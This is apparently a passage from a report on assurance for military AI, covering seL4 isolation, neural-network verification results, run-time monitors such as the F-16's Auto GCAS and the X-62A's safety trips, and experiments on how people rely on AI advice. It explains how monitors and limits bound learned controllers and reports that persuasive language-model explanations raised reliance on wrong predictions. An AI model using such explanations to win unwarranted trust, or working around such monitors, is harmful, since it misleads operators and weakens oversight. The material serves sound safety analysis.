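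A lasting lead over a rival is harder to establish. Both seL4 and the quadcopter's code are open source, and He and colleagues work mainly at Nanjing University in China, with co-authors in Switzerland and Britain. Any competent armed force can start from the same kernel and published methods. An advantage would have to come from putting them into real weapons sooner, which the Pentagon is still trying out on the Reaper.

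Software proved correct may fit the Pentagon's demand for speed better than most forms of assurance. seL4's isolation does not depend on what runs inside a partition, and the Red Team could put any code it liked there. A force could therefore install a new AI model every 30 days without repeating the kernel's proof, as long as the partitions and the connections between them stayed the same. The isolation would limit what the new model could damage, but it would give the crew no reason to believe the model's answers.

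## Proofs and flight tests of learned controllers

A verified kernel can stop a neural network from damaging the rest of an aircraft's software, but the network's own outputs can still be wrong. To guarantee something about those outputs, engineers can either prove a property of the network itself, which researchers have done mostly for small networks, or override the network whenever it is about to break a safety limit. The US Air Force has had automatic overrides in fighters since 2014, and in 2023 it used learned software to fly a fighter in practice dogfights.

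### Bounding a network's output

Many neural networks repeat two simple operations. They add up weighted inputs and then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers alone. A very small network of this kind is

*y* = ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1).

Suppose *x* is a sensor reading between 0.9 and 1.1, and engineers want to know how low or high *y* can go. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries a lower and an upper limit through each step. 2*x* runs from 1.8 to 2.2, and ReLU doesn't change it. *x* − 1 runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so its ReLU runs from 0 to 0.1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives *y* a lower limit of 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 and an upper limit of 2.2 − 0 = 2.2.

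This proves that *y* exceeds 1.6. The true range of *y* is 1.8 to 2.1, so *y* also exceeds 1.75, but the method doesn't prove that. It combined the lowest value of one term, at *x* = 0.9, with the highest value of the other, at *x* = 1.1, and no single reading produces both. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a network is unsafe. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the verifiers that researchers use on large networks as usually sound but incomplete, which means they don't certify false properties but may leave true ones undecided.

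One remedy is to split the range at *x* = 1. Below 1, the second ReLU is zero, so *y* runs from 1.8 to 2. Above 1, interval arithmetic gives 1.9 to 2.2. So *y* is at least 1.8 across the whole range, which proves the property. But each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A tighter bound can avoid the split. Over this range ReLU(*x* − 1) never rises above the straight line (*x* − 0.9)/2, so

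*y* ≥ 2*x* − (*x* − 0.9)/2 = 1.5*x* + 0.45 ≥ 1.8.

The line works better than an interval because it preserves how both terms depend on the same *x*. The best current verifiers calculate such lines for every layer and split only where the lines are too loose.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Before 2017, exact verifiers could handle networks with only 10 or 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied exact verification to networks that an engineer might want to put in an aircraft. The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. One version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried designers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. An array of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes the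 distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters but left the cases between them untested. Katz and colleagues defined ten properties over ranges of inputs and searched for any input that would violate them. They proved for 42 of the networks that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in defined situations with an intruder directly ahead. Their tool proved another property, about distant, slow intruders, for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing but ran out of time on four.

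The tool also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, and the designers planned to retrain that network. For another property, it found violations in 35 networks, and the designers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property had not allowed for that. So people had written a specification that didn't match what they wanted, even for networks with only five inputs and a clear purpose.

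Reluplex used rounded computer arithmetic, so its answers were not fully guaranteed. The proofs also showed only that the networks give certain advice, leaving for later work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The following results for the winner give an idea of the range.

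| Network | Learned numbers | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stabiliser | 275 | The drone settles instead of going out of control | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right in set situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in bounds as sensor readings shift | 45 | 17 | 0 |
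| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small-photo classifier | 3.6 million | Label survives tiny pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94 per cent does not estimate how often a proof would succeed on a military system, because researchers choose tasks that are hard enough to show differences between the tools but not hopeless, and often filter out the easy ones. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the tasks on the vision transformers undecided, though those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply computed values by each other, and straight lines approximate such products badly.

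The results also deserve less trust than the seL4 proofs, in which a proof assistant checked every step. The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they generally can't tell whether a reported proof is wrong unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that others can check. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers marked as wrong or unsupported. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the winner reported 123. That may be a real advance, but ACT had ten answers marked wrong or unsupported on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers.

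Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. Kaulen trained classifiers of small photos to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range. One labelled 83.5 per cent of test photos correctly, and the verifier could guarantee that 66 per cent would still be labelled correctly under any such change. When he trained the same type of network to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. A reconnaissance unit would have to decide whether a guarantee against faint noise is worth missing many more vehicles in ordinary conditions.

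The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks, within 2 per cent of the winner. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They drew heavily on published techniques, so any competent rival could probably do the same. That would make it hard to keep a lead in the verification tools themselves.

### Language models are much further away

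The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, had 138 million learned numbers. According to CNAS's working paper, the largest modern networks have trillions, and a model with one trillion would be more than 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. Language models are also transformers, and the winner had trouble with transformers that had well under 100,000 learned numbers.

Researchers can prove some properties of parts of small language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier words, in the first two layers of GPT-2. That model dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters. The tests on its first layer covered small neighbourhoods around five sample inputs. Such bounds may help an analyst confirm that an observation about the model's internals holds for more than one input, but they are far from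 a guarantee about the text the model produces.

The number of possible inputs is a separate obstacle. A model with a vocabulary of *V* word pieces has *V*ⁿ possible inputs of length *n*, which is about 10⁴⁷ for a vocabulary of 50,000 and inputs of only ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that only queries the model, without using its structure, might have to try them all. It proposes restricting the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as a fixed grammar. That might suit a model that fills in a standard report form, but a staff officer can phrase a question to a planning assistant in almost any way.

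One of the competition's benchmarks concerns language safety, including whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 learned parameters then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifiers examined only the small network. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to 662, but each counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

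### Why "identify the right target" resists proof

People can write properties for ACAS Xu because each input has a physical meaning, so they can agree on what the system should do when another aircraft is "300 metres away and closing". A camera image is a grid of brightness values that mean nothing individually. To verify target recognition, someone would have to define the set *T* of all grids that show an enemy tank, then prove that the network outputs "tank" exactly when the grid is in *T*. A formula for *T* would already be a perfect tank detector, so anyone who could write it would not need the network.

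Researchers get round this by proving only that the label of one photograph stays the same under small changes. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves by 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees, and the winning tool proved 93 of 100 such properties. On the traffic signs, where some of the pixel changes were larger, no tool proved any property, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45.

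A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the pictures. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, researchers joined an image generator to the controller, so that the inputs became the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. People can write properties about these quantities, and the winner proved 59 of 60. However, the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can make. If the generator never learned to draw wet tarmac, the proof doesn't extend to rain, and the generator is even less likely to produce pictures of an enemy's camouflage.

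Whether a vehicle is the "right" target depends partly on facts the image doesn't show. Even a perfect formula for identifying tanks would not establish whether a tank had changed hands that morning or whether its crew was trying to surrender.

### How a simple monitor can replace a proof

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove anything about the network. For a learned controller that must not fly into the ground, it works like this:

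1. The controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. Before the aircraft obeys, the monitor calculates where the command would take it over the next fraction of a second.
3. The monitor then checks whether a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as rolling level and pulling up, would still clear the ground from there.
4. If it would, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup flies the aircraft until the danger has passed and then returns control.

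The argument for safety resembles the one for seL4. The flight starts in a state from which the backup works, and the monitor permits only commands that lead to another such state, so the backup is always able to take over. Engineers have to show that the backup works from every state the monitor accepts, that the predictions err on the safe side, and that the monitor finishes its calculation in time. They also rely on the sensors and maps being correct. The same argument holds whether the controller is a neural network of any size or a person.

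In a simplified case, an aircraft dives towards flat ground and loses *v* metres of height per second. The backup takes τ seconds to begin and then produces an upward acceleration *a*. The monitor must act when the height falls to

*h* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*,

where *m* is a margin for errors in the map and the altimeter. With *v* = 200 metres per second, τ = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 600 metres plus the margin. A large margin interrupts attacks that would have ended safely, while a small one leaves less room for error.

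The safety limit must still be specified. That is possible for "stay above the terrain" and for "stay inside this area", the geofence on DARPA's helicopter. But a monitor that stopped a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle would have to recognise the wrong vehicle, which is the same problem that could not be specified before. Run-time assurance is therefore far more useful for flying than for choosing targets.

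### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has the best service record of any such override, but it monitors a human pilot, not a learned controller. Pilots sometimes black out in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

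The system runs in the background and pulls the aircraft up just before it is too late. The Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, one of them in a steep strafing attack. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes how it saved two more pilots who had lost consciousness, one in January 2020 and one in July.

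The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps only because the two pages were last updated at different times. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal ground collisions. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber expects it to eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

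Avoided losses are military results, so this is firmer evidence of benefit than anything from the drone trials. It is also unusually easy to judge what would have happened without the system, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of recovery. But the system's effect on fighting is less clear. The counts of pilots saved leave out nuisance activations, in which the aircraft pulls up even though the pilot has the situation under control. Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, but this is a design requirement, not a measured rate. A pull-up during an attack could spoil the pilot's aim or expose the aircraft to fire. If one nuisance activation in a thousand led to the loss of an aircraft, a thousand nuisance activations would, on average, cancel out one save.

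Defence Blog notes that pilots can override the system, and a pilot who expects needless interruptions has a reason to do so. A monitor that saves aircraft in training could then be overridden in combat, when pilots fly lowest and are most likely to find it a nuisance.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force rebuilt for testing flight software. In early December 2022, engineers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded learned controllers, called agents, into it and flew them several times within a few days. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents had gone from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School as saying the flights were the first time machine-learning agents had controlled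 the flight path of a fighter.

The team had flown 21 test flights by September 2023, when the aircraft flew against a human pilot in another F-16. Over the series, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, a pace that would be difficult if every change needed its own full safety case.

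A "safety trip" system that limited what the agents could do helped make this possible. An official on the autonomous air combat team at the Air Force Research Laboratory said that engineers could fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. Safety pilots were also on board, and AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over in the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how safe the agents were on their own, because it doesn't count any times the automatic limits intervened.

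The limits apparently gave senior officials some confidence too. According to the 310th Space Wing, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later rode in the front seat without touching the controls while agents manoeuvred against a simulated threat. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes further flights in which the aircraft practised evading missiles, with students from the test pilot school helping define the threats and evaluate the agents' decisions.

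This is the best evidence so far that assurance and speed can go together. In the net-gain calculation, assurance normally adds a delay, *D*, before a system enters service. Here the same trusted limit covered one agent after another, which may have shortened that delay. If each of the 21 flights had needed its own month-long review (an invented figure), the reviews alone would have taken 21 months, about twice as long as the whole series.

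Faster testing has not yet been shown to lead to an advantage in battle. There is also no comparison with a similar programme that had no trip system. The X-62A's safety pilots, well-understood airframe and plentiful expert attention could each explain some of the testing speed. The claim that the trip system was key comes from an official on the team that used it.

A comparison of combat results is also missing. The Air Force has not disclosed who won the dogfights, and none of these accounts compares an agent's results with and without the safety limits. The limits could help or hurt. They can only remove options from a given agent, and some of those options might win a fight. For example, an opponent who learned that the aircraft would not descend below a certain height could escape by flying lower. But an agent that has improved over many real flights with the limits in place may beat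 one that stayed in the simulator because flying it seemed too risky. To find out which effect is larger, testers could give two teams the same time and budget and let only one use the automatic limits during development. They could then test the teams' best agents against the same opponents in a simulator, with the limits on and off.

### Combining networks with written rules

Some researchers want to bring more of a system within reach of proof by dividing the work between a network and explicit rules. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, survey such designs. In simplified form, the output is

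*y* = *g*(*f*(*x*), *z*),

where *f* is a neural network, *z* is knowledge that people have written down, such as a rule or a map, and *g* combines them. The network handles messy data like pictures, and the written part handles logic that a person can read.

For example, a targeting aid might recommend a strike only if the network labels the object a tank and the map shows no hospital within 500 metres. Engineers could prove that the aid never recommends a strike within 500 metres of a hospital on the map, whatever the network does, provided the object's position is correct. Such a proof is useful and much easier than one about pixels. But if the network mistakes a school bus for a tank, the aid could still recommend striking it. The proof also covers only hospitals that someone has entered on the map.

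Hagos and Rawat argue that neuro-symbolic AI could make threat detection much more accurate and allow faster, more precise tactical decisions. To test this, evaluators would need to compare a neuro-symbolic system with an ordinary network of similar cost on the same military task. DARPA's programme for this kind of design, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, also helped fund the report on the 2026 verification competition.

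Some of that competition's benchmarks test a related idea, although they aren't presented as neuro-symbolic. One combines learned controllers with a model of how the machine moves and a written safety constraint. The verifier must show that the constraint holds throughout a certified region and that the machine never leaves that region, which is the same reasoning that makes run-time assurance safe. The proof must cover every state within set bounds, not just a small neighbourhood around one example as in the picture benchmarks. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, proving six and refuting six. The networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and two to six variables described each machine's state. The competition's drone stabiliser benchmark is similar, with 68 properties proved and 12 refuted, but it uses a small network to approximate the drone's physics. Its proofs therefore apply to a real drone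 only as far as that approximation is accurate.

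## Experiments and surveys on people using military AI

Since nobody can yet prove that a neural network picks the right target, armed forces rely on people to check its advice. One argument that interpretable AI gives a military advantage assumes that people check this advice better when they can see the reasons for it. Researchers test this by scoring people's decisions with and without explanations. Many also ask how much people trust the system, but stated trust can rise while decisions get worse.

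### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. If the system is right with probability *p*, and operators accept a share *a* of its right advice and correct a share *c* of its wrong advice, the share of correct decisions is

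*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose the advice is right 80 per cent of the time. Without explanations, operators accept 95 per cent of the right advice and correct 40 per cent of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 99 per cent of the right advice but correct only 20 per cent of the wrong advice. Over 1,000 recommendations, operators would make 840 correct decisions without explanations and 832 with them.

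| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 760 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Wrong advice corrected | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Advice followed, right or wrong | 880 | 952 |
| Correct decisions | 840 (84%) | 832 (83.2%) |

With explanations, operators follow the advice more often, so they would probably report more trust, but they make eight more mistakes. At these acceptance rates, explanations improve accuracy only if the advice is right more than 83.3 per cent of the time.

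Explanations also change the kind of mistake operators make, which the total doesn't show. If every recommendation is to strike, explanations raise the number of strikes on the wrong object from 120 to 160 and reduce the number of real targets wrongly spared from 40 to 8. A commander facing an armoured column might welcome that trade-off, but one fighting in a crowded city probably wouldn't.

### How much explanations add to advice

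*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than people or the AI, whichever did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

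The relative skill of person and machine mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. On bird pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people and the AI together were right 90 per cent of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time. When they made the final choice with the AI's help, they were right 69 per cent of the time, which was still less often than the AI alone.

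Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, an experienced imagery analyst may catch bad advice without an explanation, and a novice may lack the knowledge to catch it even with one. The researchers suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does better than people. Only three of the experiments tried such a fixed division, and the result was positive but not statistically significant.

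Their finding on explanations comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled direct comparisons between AI advice with and without an explanation, covering 7,706 participants. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

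Even that average may overstate how much explanations help. The effect was 0.28 in the studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those at low risk, which is too small to distinguish from zero. No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. Explanations could still help with particular tasks, and Haag argues that much depends on how well the display suits the decision.

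An effect of 0.09 is also very hard to detect in one experiment. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the usual significance level. Few armed forces could spare nearly 4,000 trained operators for that. A small military experiment may therefore fail to detect a real benefit, or show a large one by chance.

### When a language model writes the reasons

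Most of those studies tested older kinds of explanation, such as a list of the facts that counted most towards a prediction. Language models can write an argument instead. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether such arguments help people decide. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public recruited online.

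Each participant read a short table of facts about a person and judged either whether that person's income was above a threshold or whether that person, a student, would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o model gave a prediction, which was right between 67 and 76 per cent of the time depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

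After allowing for the difference between the two tasks, the type of explanation accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. With 80 people in each explanation condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out a gain as small as Haag's. Its results on reliance are more worrying. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This resembles the worked example, in which accepting the AI's predictions more often brings no net benefit.

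Decisions also took longest with the extremely persuasive explanations. The real delay was longer than recorded, because the clock started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen, one word at a time. The program also showed participants after every case whether they had been right, an advantage that an operator in war would usually lack.

Sometimes people's main problem is ignoring good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, even though their confidence had increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. If it was that accurate on these questions, participants would have done far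 better by accepting every answer.

That experiment had only about 27 participants, judging by its published test statistics. The fixed order may also have reduced the effect of the explanations, because participants had already answered twice before seeing one and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to reduce under-reliance without encouraging over-reliance. This suits civilian settings where low trust is usually a mistake. In war, an operator may distrust a system because the enemy is feeding it false data, and a supporting explanation would then give the operator a reason to ignore a justified suspicion.

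### Displays for people who supervise robots

Military researchers have mostly studied a different kind of explanation, displays that show an operator the intended actions of a robot or planning program. DARPA's Explainable AI programme (2017 to 2021) covered both kinds. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two test areas. In the first, a network classified data for intelligence analysts, and in the second, a learned controller ran an autonomous system through simulated missions. Gunning and Aha (2019) report in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that the teams assessed users' understanding, trust and task performance. Measuring all three can reveal when trust improves but performance doesn't.

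*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by one of the programme's teams, reports that many learned controllers that seemed to perform well were so brittle that the team could not usefully explain them. If tiny changes in a situation produce unrelated actions, any simple explanation of the controller's behaviour will be wrong about the next case. The team also had to tailor explanations to each scenario, which would add to their cost in a force with hundreds of different systems.

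Later work on RELAX, a system that explains learned controllers to military users, has produced more encouraging claims. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) reports an interview with Jeff Druce, a scientist who works on RELAX at the contractor Charles River Analytics. His team gave people controllers that did well in some situations and badly in others, then tested whether explanations helped them know when to deploy each one. Druce said the explanations led to statistically significant improvements in users' understanding of the controllers, their choices about when to use them and their trust in them. The design is good because users who accepted a controller blindly would make bad choices in situations where it was weak. But the account doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, and Druce's company has an interest in the result.

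Other experiments put people in charge of several unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants carried out missions by giving orders through a computer, and a planning program recommended a first and second choice for each mission. Every participant worked with three levels of transparency, meaning three amounts of information about the program's reasoning. Comparing each participant's results across the levels removes the effect of differences in skill, so this design needs fewer participants than comparing separate groups. However, researchers have to make sure that practice with one display doesn't distort the results for the next.

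Many such displays follow a three-tier model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. The display first gives the program's goal and current plan, then the reasons for the plan, and finally the predicted outcome if the operator agrees. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes tests of displays based on this model in two military tasks. In one, infantry worked with a ground robot, and in the other, a person managed a team of different robotic vehicles. As transparency increased, people and machines performed better together, and people's trust more closely matched the program's merits.

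*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which greater transparency could improve performance without increasing the workload operators reported. Transparency also raised trust, but adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further. That plateau is a good sign if the uncertainty information reminded operators that a plan might fail.

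*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, reports similar results from tests of displays for a system that steers ships clear of collisions. Transparency affected people's awareness of the situation and their performance, but not their mental workload. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence science organisation, treats performance, response time, awareness, workload and perceived usability as separate outcomes. Separating them matters for judging military advantage because a display that people find easy to use may still slow them down.

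These results look better than Haag's average, possibly because a display that shows where a vehicle is going, and how likely it is to arrive in time, can give an operator new facts to check against the map. A written argument about a prediction mostly repeats facts already on the screen. The results may also look better because researchers often tested displays built on a model they favoured.

Showing people an AI's uncertainty seems promising, but the evidence is mixed. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that people made better decisions with this information than with a prediction alone. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence had no significant effect. This could be because a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. If a network identifies a decoy as a real target with 95 per cent confidence, the figure makes the operator's job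 harder.

None of these displays requires interpretability. An engineer can build an excellent screen for a planning program by showing its route and fuel estimates, without knowing how the network that recognises vehicles works internally.

### Cadets, officers and the public

Researchers have also asked whether soldiers are especially likely to trust machines too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. People with algorithm aversion do the opposite and reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

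*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on over-reliance on algorithms and aversion to them. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person tried to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Someone who gives up a correct answer to follow bad advice has relied too much on it. The human analyst serves as a control, since a person who resists all advice equally has no special aversion to algorithms.

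In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to both kinds of error, and their trust in the algorithm better matched its merits.

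Kahn and colleagues think military education and teaching about AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before any training. The cadets who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit may also have been more careful than those who didn't. Timing may matter too, because the public had answered by 2023 and the cadets answered in 2025, when chatbots were much more familiar. A stronger test would assign cadets at random to receive the AI training before or after the experiment.

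The cadet study did not test explanations, but its findings are relevant to how useful explanations would be. If ordinary training already teaches people to rely on AI appropriately, explanations can add less, and the same training can cover many systems. However, a 12-minute survey of cadets is poor evidence of how officers would behave during a long operation.

Surveys of attitudes provide weaker evidence about behaviour. According to Kahn and colleagues, Lushenko and Sparrow found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of its appropriate use and oversight. Such answers may help predict whether officers will support buying a system, which bears on the adoption route, but they are less useful for predicting what the same officers will do once it is running. An officer who favours strict oversight on a questionnaire may still approve one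 recommendation after another at the end of a night shift.

### Can explanations create false confidence?

Critics of explanations worry that they make people more confident than the advice deserves. A fluent reason feels like evidence, but it is evidence only if the system produces convincing reasons more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If *r* is the chance of a convincing explanation for right advice and *w* is the chance for wrong advice, then after reading a convincing explanation an operator should hold that

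odds that the advice is right = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/*w*.

If a language model's advice is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If the model writes a convincing explanation 90 per cent of the time whether its advice is right or wrong, the explanation leaves those odds unchanged, and an operator who feels surer after reading it is mistaken. If the model writes a convincing explanation for 90 per cent of its right advice but only 45 per cent of its wrong advice, a convincing explanation is useful because it raises the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89 per cent. The experiments with language models suggest that many of their explanations are closer to the first case, where the explanation doesn't help separate right advice from wrong. In one experiment, confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, and in the other, reliance on wrong predictions rose.

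This objection applies to explanations that people can't check. If the system highlights a patch of a picture that contains only mud, or proposes a route that crosses a destroyed bridge, the operator has a definite reason to reject the advice. Operators could practise with wrong recommendations backed by persuasive reasons, so that they learn to look for facts they can verify. The West Point results are consistent with training being helpful, but nobody in that study practised against misleading explanations.

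In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should change what they measure in AI systems. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a good standard for a system that classifies vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers. Pfaff argues that it works less well for a system that predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a campaign plan, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan that rested on a coincidence in the data may succeed.

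For such problems, Pfaff proposes measuring how well the team of people and machines fits its surroundings. Commanders and their staffs would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether the team forms plausible explanations that suit the context, and whether the team makes timely decisions and changes them in response to feedback. They would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the team's understanding was diverging from events.

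Pfaff also repeats a warning that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Kahn and colleagues cite supporting research in which people made more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The danger depends on whether the accuracy lasts. Suppose a system is right 99 per cent of the time, and its complacent operators accept 99 per cent of its right advice but correct only 5 per cent of its mistakes. They still decide correctly 98 per cent of the time. If an enemy trick then cuts the system's accuracy to 60 per cent and the operators carry on as before, they are right only 61 per cent of the time. The more alert operators from the first example, who accept 95 per cent of right advice and correct 40 per cent of wrong advice, would be right 73 per cent of the time.

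Repeated checks of fit might reveal such a collapse sooner than a validation score from before the war. But Pfaff's proposal is a commentary without an experiment, and it sets no threshold for when a commander should stop relying on a system. It also relies on plausible explanations, which is risky because language models are good at producing them for wrong answers. The method works best when feedback is quick and accurate, and an enemy preparing an ambush will try to make everything look normal until the attack begins.

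Some questions remain uncertain however good the display is. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss or an opponent's choice in rock, paper, scissors. More data may improve the estimate of the odds without revealing the next result. They also cite research finding that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated. An explanation that presents a single confident account of the enemy's intentions may therefore hide the prediction's unavoidable uncertainty.

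### Fear, tiredness and an opponent

The online, classroom and simulator studies were not designed to reproduce fear or days without sleep, which could make people rely on a machine too much or too little. A tired operator may accept whatever the machine recommends because checking takes effort. A frightened one may reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but under extreme stress the crew relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

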